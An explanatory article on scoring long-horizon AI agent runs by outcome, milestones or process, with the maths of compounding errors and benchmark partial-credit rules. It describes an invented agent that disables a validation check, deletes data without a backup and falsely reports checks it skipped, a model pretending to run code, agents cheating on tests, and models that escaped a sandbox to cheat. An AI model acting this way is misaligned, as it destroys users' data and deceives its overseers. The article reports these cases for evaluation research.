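# Scoring the process versus the outcome of long-horizon AI agent runs

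## What can be scored in an agent run

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads an instruction, writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser. It then reads the result and picks the next action, and the loop continues until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to final submission. A run's *transcript* is the full record of the written reasoning, the actions and the tool results.

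Some runs end after a handful of tool calls. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, describe others that go on for thousands of actions and millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Long-horizon tasks are the ones that call for such runs: work that would take a skilled person hours or days, with later steps that build on earlier ones. (Researchers often rate agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which they predict a given success rate, usually 50%.)

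An evaluator can score a long agent run's final result, its intermediate achievements or the record of how the agent worked, whereas a chatbot's reply to a single question offers little to grade except the answer. Most agent benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare agents, score only the final result. When there are few runs to learn from, this discards a lot of useful information. Long runs are expensive, and their transcripts are too large for experts to review consistently. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, started from this difficulty.

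### One run, three scores

Suppose that an online shop copies each day's orders into a reporting table overnight, and a dashboard shows managers the revenue. Since Monday, the dashboard's revenue figures have been too low. On Thursday, an engineer asks an agent to find and fix the fault, restore the figures for Monday to Wednesday, and leave a note for the team. Under the team's standing rules, nobody may change the reporting table without copying it first, and nobody may switch off a validation check. The run below is invented.

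| Step | What the agent does | Milestone reached | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request and the team's rules | | Sound |
| 2 | Searches the logs; every nightly job finished without an error | | Sound |
| 3 | Compares the dashboard with the payment company's records; all three days are short | Fault confirmed | Sound |
| 4 | Lists the missing orders; every one is in Swiss francs | Missing orders identified | Sound |
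| 5 | Finds that the shop now writes these amounts with an apostrophe (1'250.00) and that the import script discards amounts it cannot parse | Cause found | Sound |
| 6 | Rewrites the faulty line of the script | | Sound |
| 7 | Tries the new script on a sample file; the missing orders come through | Repair works | Sound |
| 8 | Starts to reload the three days; a validation check halts the reload and reports duplicate orders | | Sound |
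| 9 | Switches the check off | | Breaks a rule |
| 10 | Deletes the three days from the reporting table without copying it, then loads them again | Data reloaded | Breaks a rule |
| 11 | Compares Monday and Wednesday with the payment records, finds that both match, and skips Tuesday | | Careless |
| 12 | Writes a note claiming to have checked all three days, and submits | | False statement |

The validation check was right. Tuesday's file contained 14 orders twice, so the dashboard now shows too much revenue for that day.

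An *outcome score* depends only on the final result or the final state of the environment. Here a script compares the dashboard with the payment records and passes the run only if all three days match. Tuesday does not match, so the score is 0 regardless of the cheerful note. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

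A *milestone* is an intermediate achievement, defined in advance, that marks progress through a task. The evaluator of this run listed six: the five in the table, and correct figures for all three days. The agent reached five, for a score of 5/6, or 0.83. This is one form of *partial credit*, a score between 0 and 1 for a run that meets some but not all requirements. Another form is to count only the correct days, which would give 2/3, or 0.67.

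A *process score* rates the quality or permissibility of the reasoning and actions in a run, whatever its result. Eight of the 12 steps were sound, which again gives 0.67. But with equal weights, skipping a comparison lowers the score as much as deleting data without a copy. If the evaluator gives a weight of 4 to each step that could destroy or conceal something (9, 10 and 12) and 1 to each of the others, the score falls to 8/21, or 0.38. If any serious violation disqualifies a run, the score falls to 0.

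So the run failed, or it very nearly succeeded, or it shows an agent that nobody should leave alone with a database.

### Progress and conduct

Milestones measure how far the agent got, while process scores measure how well it acted. People often confuse the two, since both are based on what happens during the run. If Tuesday's file had contained no duplicates and the validation check had raised a false alarm, the same 12 actions would have earned an outcome score of 1 and all six milestones, but the process score would have been the same. In the original example, a more careful agent could have stopped at step 8, left the check on and asked the engineer about the duplicates. It would have reached only four of the six milestones, fewer than the reckless agent, even though it had done nothing wrong.

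Process and outcome scores can also disagree for real agents. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked three agents how many points the drivers over 28 scored in the Formula 1 race after the one in which Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. They scored each agent's compliance out of 100 using a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, weighted by importance. The agent built on GPT-4.1 found the right answer but scored 84, losing points because it added up the total without the code tool that the checklist required. GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini both got the answer wrong, so they would tie on outcome alone. But GPT-4.1-mini worked methodically and scored 97, despite an error about the drivers, while o3-mini scored 25 because it skipped the race calendar, settled on the wrong race and pretended to run code.

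That is one task, picked as an illustration, so it shows that the scores can disagree but not how often they do. It also shows how easily a process checklist can end up measuring progress. Three of the 12 questions check whether the agent named the right race, the right following race and the right five drivers. These are milestones, although Gritta and colleagues state that their checklist scores the process and not partial correctness of the answer. GPT-4.1-mini lost its points on one of these three questions, so a checklist that scored only conduct would, if anything, have put it further ahead of the agent that solved the task.

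In a larger comparison, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026, *Beyond Task Completion*) tested three models on a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customers. They multiplied the benchmark's score (1 for success, 0 for failure) by the scores on six other checks, also 1 or 0, so a run that failed any check scored 0. The checks were whether the agent obeyed company policy, described that policy accurately, reported data faithfully, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking (0.68 to 0.61) but a lower rate of successes that also passed all six checks (0.16 to 0.27).

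Across the models and both settings, 27% to 78% of reported successes failed at least one check. Cao and colleagues call these "corrupt successes", which is a bit strong for some of them, since the multiplication penalizes a misquoted rule as much as a forbidden refund.

### Four uses of a score

Which score is right depends on what somebody wants to do with it.

One use of scoring is to measure what a model can do. Breaking rules does not make an agent less capable, and a criminal directing one will not mind if it breaks them. The outcome therefore seems the natural thing to score, but it can overstate ability if the agent cheats. Evaluators use "cheating" to mean raising the score by exploiting the test environment or using a disallowed strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. For example, the pipeline agent could have copied the payment company's totals straight into the dashboard.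 The script would have passed the run, but the evaluator would have learned nothing about whether the agent can repair a pipeline. Evaluators usually have to look at the transcript to catch this.

Another use is to judge whether people can trust an agent with real work, which depends largely on its conduct. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch, a separate line of work in a software project. Both get a 0. The shop's engineer would probably forgive the 14 duplicate orders sooner than the note claiming a check had been done when it hadn't.

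Scores also help developers find out why an agent failed. Milestones show where a run stalled, and developers can look for the cause in the transcript. The cause may lie outside the agent. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After these faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive set of tools and prompts, it scored 95%. Faults in a benchmark can also give a false picture of a whole field. Kirgis and colleagues read transcripts from the airline half of the customer-service benchmark and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average rate at which 13 agents solved a task five times out of five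 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The last use of scores is in training, where developers reward a model for runs that score well and the model learns to do more of whatever earned the reward. An outcome score would reward the reckless pipeline agent whenever the validation check happened to be wrong, and milestones would reward it for reaching step 10 by any route. Some developers therefore train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps themselves. Narrow scores can distort behavior even when they measure the right thing. Anthropic warns that if a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, the agent may end up searching for almost everything.

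### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

The evaluations with the highest stakes test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or could do much of the work itself. These evaluations don't test whether the model behaves as its developer intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if its user wants to cause harm. It pictures the harm as a gate at the top of a ladder, where a state or an expert has already built some of the rungs and AI may add more. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment, but the user would still need centrifuges.

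Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can test a single skill or a larger part of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, calls these bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. A bottleneck assessment tests a particular skill that experts believe would get an attacker past an obstacle to causing harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. A threat simulation runs a substantial part of the attack from start to finish. It takes more resources to run, but it does not depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck.

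The results inform decisions through a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said it will require stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", each of them the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable path. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model at the "High" level could make known routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one at the "Critical" level could open up routes that didn't exist before. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. When its models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger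 safeguards, more testing and additional security controls.

An underestimate can lead to a dangerous model being released with no special protection. Google considers a model acceptable to deploy if it has reached none of Google's thresholds, so no later step in the procedure is sure to catch the mistake. But the company does set lower "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level.

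Overestimates also harm people, though the harm is harder to see. Security strict enough for the most dangerous models slows research, and Google advises against the highest security levels for cyber capabilities partly because of the "costs to innovation". Restricting models that are good at hacking also keeps them from people who defend computer systems. CSIS gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After a break-in, it used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

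In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Any score they gained that way was worthless as a measure of the intended tasks, but the break-in was better evidence of their hacking ability than the test was. An evaluator who saw only the final scores would have known neither that the scores were invalid nor that the models could carry out such a break-in.

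### Three positions

People who hold that only the end state counts argue that agents often find good solutions no evaluator thought of, and that it makes no sense to penalize them for doing so. Anthropic leans this way, advising that it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took", although its sample test for a refund agent also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity. Kirgis and colleagues sum up the outcome-only view as "a win is a win". They object that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and an agent that won by luck or a loophole may fail if the setting changes slightly.

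Others hold that partial progress must count, because an agent that almost succeeds differs from one that never gets started. Anthropic agrees, and considers a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but cannot process the refund meaningfully better than one that fails at once. It is surely better for a developer, but the customer still has no refund, and whether the first agent is any closer to delivering one depends on how hard the missing step is.

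The third camp holds that scores must take conduct into account, at least where mistakes have serious consequences. Gritta and colleagues want benchmarks for medicine, finance and law to include a compliance checklist alongside the answer. Someone has to write down the proper procedure in advance, and reasonable people will disagree about it. On one customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for. The run failed the test. Anthropic considers Claude's solution the better one, though the airline might disagree.

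## The mathematics of scoring long tasks

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent has a 0.95 probability of passing each one, independently of the others. The agent completes the whole task in 36% of its runs, but on average it passes 12.2 steps, or 61% of the task, before its first failure. An evaluator could correctly report either figure. We can calculate the gap between them, and how both change as agents improve, with simple arithmetic.

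### Success and average progress

Suppose an agent has to pass n steps in order, and a failed step ends the run. Suppose also that its chance of passing each step is p, regardless of what came before. The agent has to pass every step to finish, so the chances multiply and the success rate is pⁿ.

For average progress, take the steps one at a time. The agent gets through the first step with probability p, through the second with probability p², and so on up to pⁿ for the last. The average number of steps passed before the first failure is the sum of these chances:

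p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p)

For a task of 20 steps, the two formulas give:

| Chance of passing each step | Runs that finish | Average steps passed before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 12.2 |
| 0.98 | 67% | 16.3 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 18.0 |

From the first row to the last, the success rate rises almost sevenfold, while average progress a little more than doubles. A third scoring rule lets the run continue after a failed step and counts every step passed. The average number of steps passed is then np, which is 18 out of 20 for the agent in the first row. That agent, with a 90% chance at each step, can score 12%, 40% or 90%, depending on the rule.

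Average progress is most useful for weak agents. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the success rate goes from about one run in a million to one in 27,000, and no evaluator will pay for enough runs to detect the difference. But average progress goes from 1.0 steps to 1.5, and a couple of hundred runs of each agent would usually be enough to tell them apart. The best mathematical argument for partial credit is that milestones can show large differences between agents that both score zero on outcome.

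For strong agents, a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task they can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the success formula for the number of steps a task can have before the success rate drops to s. The result is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the chance of passing each step. With s at 50%, an agent that passes 99% of steps can handle about 69 of them, and one that passes 99.9% can handle about 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement is less than one percentage point, which a reader could easily mistake for stalled progress.

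### When one step is the bottleneck

All of this assumes the steps are equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent passes each of the first 19 steps with probability 0.99 but the last one with probability 0.01. It completes an average of 17.2 of the 20 steps but finishes only 0.8% of its runs. An agent with the same average progress on 20 equally hard steps would finish 75%.

If the hard step comes first instead of last, the success rate is still 0.8%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But average progress falls from 17.2 steps to 0.18. An evaluator who compared two such tasks by milestones would conclude that the agent had nearly mastered the task with the hard step last and had almost no ability at the other.

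Average progress also barely changes when the agent gets better at the hard step, which is the one improvement that matters. With the hard step back at the end, raising the agent's chance of passing it from 0.01 to 0.5 increases the success rate from 0.8% to 41%, but increases average progress only from 17.2 steps to 17.6. The uranium example from the previous section is similar, because a model can explain enrichment very well to somebody who has no centrifuges. If the user then gets centrifuges, most of the danger appears at once, but a progress score that had been high for years hardly changes.

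Averaging across steps hides the bottleneck, which a list of how often the agent passed each step would have shown. Some evaluators multiply these pass rates to estimate how often the agent completes the full task. To do that, they need a reasonable estimate for the hardest step, which has the fewest successes.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The same formula, pⁿ, was central to a dispute about whether large language models acquire abilities suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent" abilities as those absent from small models and present in large ones. On a graph, accuracy stays near zero as models grow, then rises sharply. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, no one could predict them by testing smaller models.

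Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric can produce these jumps. Suppose that a model's chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly as the model grows. If an answer has L tokens and only a perfect answer counts, accuracy is roughly p to the power L, which stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The average number of wrong tokens is roughly L(1 − p), which falls in step with the error rate. (The formula for accuracy treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they are not.)

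They tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped at the largest model sizes when the answers had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and found that scores improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Some of the curve had looked flat because the earlier tests had too few questions to detect rare successes.

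In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The most convincing demonstration of the metric's effect used small image classifiers that improved smoothly with size. When researchers gave credit only if a network labeled every image in a set correctly, an ability seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew, though nobody had ever claimed emergent abilities for such networks.

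Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that all-or-nothing success is often what people want. The example is asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The answer 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help anyone who needed the sum. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, makes a similar argument about an athlete in training. The height the athlete can jump grows gradually, but the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle changes quickly, and the hurdle is real. Barak adds that many real tasks need a series of parts to all go right, and that people often cannot list the parts until somebody has solved the task.

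Schaeffer and colleagues had not denied this. They wrote that language models might well have emergent abilities, and that the best metric arguably depends on what people prefer. An attacker who needs every step to work fails if any step fails, however the evaluator scores the attempt. For forecasting, it matters more whether a smooth metric measured on weaker models can predict when stronger ones will start to complete the whole task. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

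Later work by some of the same people gave Wei's doubt some support. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log probability a model assigned to the text of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. But a multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model assigns to a few particular wrong answers, which fluctuates. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, the share of questions with a strong correlation fell to 40%, and it fell further when they measured accuracy. Using the Brier score, a smooth measure of the error in the model's probabilities, did not restore the lost predictability,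 although the 2023 paper had used it to make jumps disappear.

Similarly, a milestone score may rise smoothly for years and still predict full success poorly if success also depends on something no milestone measures.

Smooth metrics can also give nearly full credit to an answer that is far off. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that a model which adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724 is one token away from the right answer, but 7,000 away in value. All-or-nothing metrics can create jumps in measured ability, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed, but Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci also review evidence that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes, with different random seeds. Near the size where an ability appeared, the models split into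 a group that had learned the task and a group that had not. The chance of learning the task rose smoothly with size, but most individual models fell clearly into one group or the other. In a second experiment, on a language benchmark, the groups stayed distinct under a continuous score.

### The half-life of an agent

Real tasks do not come divided into 20 equal steps. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that estimates agents' time horizons, measures tasks by how long they take humans. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's results in which the agent runs the same risk of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. The success rate is still pⁿ, but n counts minutes instead of steps. In this model, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it succeeds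 at a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

In this model, an agent's time horizon at a success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times its horizon at a success rate q. For 80% and 50%, the ratio is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a 90% horizon of 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. Adding another nine to the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

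Ord compared this prediction with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time. Its horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. That is lower than the predicted 0.322, though Ord considered it within the margin of error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's March 2026 estimates for the same model, which are about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The new estimates moved the ratio from below the prediction to above it, so this comparison is a weak test of the theory.

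One weakness of assuming a constant risk per minute is that it uses human minutes to count chances of failing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks were for AI agents and compared this with how long the tasks took humans. Difficulty for the agents hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Under a constant risk per minute, an agent that solved 90% of two-minute tasks would solve only 21% of 30-minute ones. For longer tasks, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.

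### Recovery and correlated errors

Ord took the good fit of the half-life model as a hint that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The most obvious objection to multiplying step probabilities is that an agent can recover from a wrong step. For example, the pipeline agent in the previous section switched off a check that had found duplicate orders. If it had compared Tuesday's figures at step 11, as it claimed in its note, it would still have found the duplicates and could have removed them.

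Suppose an agent gets a step right with probability p, and otherwise notices and repairs the mistake with probability r before moving on. Its chance of passing the step is p + (1 − p)r. An agent that gets 90% of steps right the first time and repairs half of its mistakes passes each step with probability 0.95, so it finishes 36% of 20-step tasks. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, it finishes 82%. An evaluator who counted only first attempts would calculate 0.90 to the power of 20, or 12%, in both cases, which is far too low.

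The multiplication still works if p is defined carefully. Li and colleagues define a unit of work to include any self-correction within it, such as one cycle of editing, testing and retrying code. They let p be the lowest chance of completing a unit correctly, given that all earlier units were correct. The chance of getting all n units right is then at least pⁿ, even if the units are not independent. Repairs to earlier units can raise the final success rate further, but checking cannot undo some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

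Correlated errors are a subtler problem. Suppose an agent passes every step on half of its tasks and 80% of steps on the other half. Its average chance per step is 0.90, the same as in the first row of the table, but it finishes 51% of its runs instead of 12%. Its failures cluster on the hard tasks, where one failure loses the run and further failures make no difference. Whenever the chance per step varies between tasks, averaging it across tasks before multiplying over steps underestimates the success rate.

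### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Humans do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would have reduced their success to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at fixing failed subtasks, but added that the data pooled people of different ability, which would have a similar effect.

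*Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, a blog post by Hamilton (2026), fits a more flexible curve to the same data. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when machines break down, gives a success rate of exp(−(t/s)ᵏ) for a task of length t, where s sets the time scale and k sets how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is less than 1, and rises if k is more than 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, an agent or human that gets through the early part of a task is likely to finish it, and humans more so than agents.

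Ord accepted the correction within two weeks. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which he published in February 2026, replaces the constant rate with a Weibull curve that has a k of about 0.6 for AI agents. The change has a large effect at high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 99% horizon of 3 seconds if k is 0.6, compared with 52 seconds under the half-life model. The data can't settle whether this is right. Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted seven language models better than METR's logistic curve did, and the logistic curve fitted another seven better. Ord called such horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems fair because the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is about a twentieth of the one under METR's.

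A curve may also fall because some tasks are harder than others, even if the risk within each task is constant, as Ord had noted in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. It succeeds at 43% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, its success rate at two hours would be only 18%. The actual rate is higher because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour, so nearly all its successes at either length come from the easy half.

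Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no curve of this kind can rule out a risk that rises within tasks, however much data goes into it. This is because a single success rate at each length cannot separate a change in risk from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Zhao's solution is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at an equally demanding task twice as long. If the risk falls during a task, the second half of the longer task is safer, so the equivalent task must be more than twice as long. If the risk rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

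Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. For the strongest models, the equivalent task was typically only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising risk. No main analysis gave any model a confidence interval wholly on the side of a falling risk. In the older of two data releases, the intervals for all five of the strongest models lay wholly on the side of a rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. The newer release is less clear. Nine of ten strong models showed a rising risk in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed humans instead of estimating.

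This evidence justifies withdrawing the claim that risk falls within a task, but it does not establish that risk rises. The method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. If tasks that take humans longer are also harder for agents per minute, they could produce the same results without risk rising within a task. Zhao recommends running agents on shortened and full versions of the same task.

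Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They designed the task to require no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, and even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

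The researchers then edited the history that the models saw. Even when the history contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further when they inserted wrong totals, and it kept falling as they added more. Larger models were just as prone to this. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, likewise found that the risk of failure accelerated during a run, and warned operators to expect worse performance than a constant failure rate would predict.

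When a single mistake fails the run, only the first of these two effects, the decline with a clean history, lowers the success rate. The run has already failed before the model's own mistakes can mislead it. Being misled by earlier mistakes does lower partial credit for later steps, as well as the success rate of an agent that could otherwise have recovered. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, models that reason in writing before they answer were largely not misled by their earlier mistakes. They could also complete many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100, while DeepSeek-V3, without such reasoning, failed at four.

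## How benchmarks award partial credit

A benchmark that gives partial credit needs a rule for scoring unfinished tasks. Designers have chosen very different rules, and two reasonable rules can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### Milestones, with and without a bonus

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, simulated a small software company with its own code host, file store and chat server, and with colleagues played by a language model. They gave agents 175 office tasks and divided each one into milestones worth a set number of points. A run's score is

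0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent earned every point, otherwise 0)

The pipeline agent from the first section reached five of its six milestones. If each milestone is worth one point, this formula gives the agent 0.42, while the plain share of milestones is 0.83. Reaching the sixth would have raised its score to 1, so the last milestone adds seven times as much as any of the others. An unfinished run always scores less than 0.5, so an agent that finishes one task and gets nowhere on another always outscores an agent that almost finishes both.

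The bonus keeps the score fairly close to the success rate, but it makes the progress in unfinished runs hard to see. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models in these early tests, finished 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%. Working backwards, it earned an average of about 26% of the points on the tasks it didn't finish. GPT-4o, with a success rate of 8.6% and a score of 16.7%, earned about 18% on its unfinished tasks. Gemini finished three and a half times as many tasks, but the two models were much closer on what they left undone. (Gemini's leftovers were probably harder, since it had already finished more of the easy tasks.)

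*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had used a simpler rule with no bonus. The household task of putting a clean egg in the microwave has four subgoals: open the fridge, take an egg, clean it, and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge earns 0.25. The "progress rate" is the highest share of subgoals the agent has met at any point so far, so it can never fall. An agent that cleaned the egg and then threw it away would keep its 0.75.

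AgentBoard's progress rate was meant to tell weak models apart, and it did. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, but their progress rates were further apart, at 18.9% and 24.6%. The progress rate also reversed some rankings. CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% versus 25.8%) but succeeded less often (7.6% versus 10.0%). AgentBoard attributes this to the larger model often failing to issue the "finish" command on tasks with tools, and treats progress as the better guide to overall ability. Relying on progress makes sense for a developer deciding which model to improve, but less sense for a customer who needs the work finished.

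### Rubric trees and reference solutions

A flat list of milestones gets unwieldy for a project with hundreds of parts. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded them using rubrics with 8,316 separate requirements in total. Each rubric is a tree. The top item is replicating the whole paper, and the items below it are the paper's main contributions, which divide further until an expert could check each requirement in less than 15 minutes. Each requirement at the bottom scores 1 or 0, and every item above that level gets the weighted average of the items directly below it.

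The bottom requirements are of three kinds: the agent wrote correct code, the code ran, and the results match the paper. Suppose a paper has two contributions, with weights of 2 and 1, and each contribution has one requirement of each kind, equally weighted. An agent writes correct code for both but runs only the first, and its results don't match the paper. The first contribution scores 2/3 and the second 1/3, so the agent's overall score is (2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3)/3, or 0.56, even though it reproduced none of the paper's results.

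Starace and colleagues accept that a rubric could grade only whether results match, since that is what replication means. They included the other two kinds of criteria so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. The best agent in their tests, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, which could mean it reproduced a fifth of the results or none of them. They also offer a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades only the code. OpenAI's o1 had a correlation of 0.48 between its scores on the two versions, which is weak given that the full version also grades the code.

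A clear advantage of a tree is that an evaluator can split an easy requirement into five parts without giving it more weight, because the parts share the weight of the original. In a flat list with equal weights, the five parts would together count five times as much.

Some tasks have no finish line at all, such as making a program run faster. METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research tasks, scales the result so that the starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1:

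(result − start) ÷ (reference − start)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at the start and 40 in the reference solution. An agent that gets it down to 70 seconds scores 0.5, and one that reaches 25 seconds scores 1.25. This rule needs no milestones and has no ceiling, so it can show that an agent has outperformed the expert. But the score depends on how hard the expert tried. If the reference had taken 60 seconds, the 70-second program would have scored 0.75. The score also depends on the scale used. With the original 40-second reference, measuring the logarithm of the run time would reduce the 70-second program's score from 0.5 to 0.39.

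### Checklists applied to transcripts

Many benchmarks have only a pass-or-fail test, but researchers have published thousands of transcripts from them. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, devised a way to award partial credit from such transcripts. A language model first writes a checklist, usually of about eight items, from a task's instructions and official test, without access to any runs. Each item must quote the instructions word for word. A judge model then reads the transcript and marks each item yes, no or undecidable. The score is the number of yeses divided by the total number of yeses and noes. In a second version, the official result counts as one more item.

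The main example is a task to analyze sales data. Three runs failed the official test but satisfied three, five and nine of the nine checklist items. With the failed test as a tenth item, they score 3/10, 5/10 and 9/10. The transcript of the third run showed that it met every requirement, but the official test rejected the saved file.

A penalty of 0.1 is very small for somebody who needs that file. The penalty also depends on the length of the list. On a bug-fixing task with only three items, the failed test reduced a run's score from 1 to 0.75.

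Qin and colleagues used the checklists to study "skills", written instructions that teach an agent a procedure. They compared 1,946 pairs of runs, each with one run that had a skill and one that didn't. Both runs failed in 879 pairs, so a pass-or-fail score would show no difference between them. The checklist score was more than 0.10 higher with the skill in 20.9% of these pairs and more than 0.10 lower in 18.7%. The checklist does pick up differences between failed runs, but since the skill lowered scores almost as often as it raised them, much of the difference could be ordinary variation between two runs of the same agent.

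Leaving out undecidable items can inflate the score of a run whose transcript contains little evidence. With three yeses, one no and five undecidable items, a run scores 0.75, even though its transcript supports only three of the nine requirements. Qin and colleagues therefore report the share of decidable items next to the score. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the judge could not decide 42.1% of items. Qin and colleagues also paired a successful run with a failed run of the same task, and the two runs had the same score in 58 of the 74 pairs they could compare.

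### Grading the records left behind

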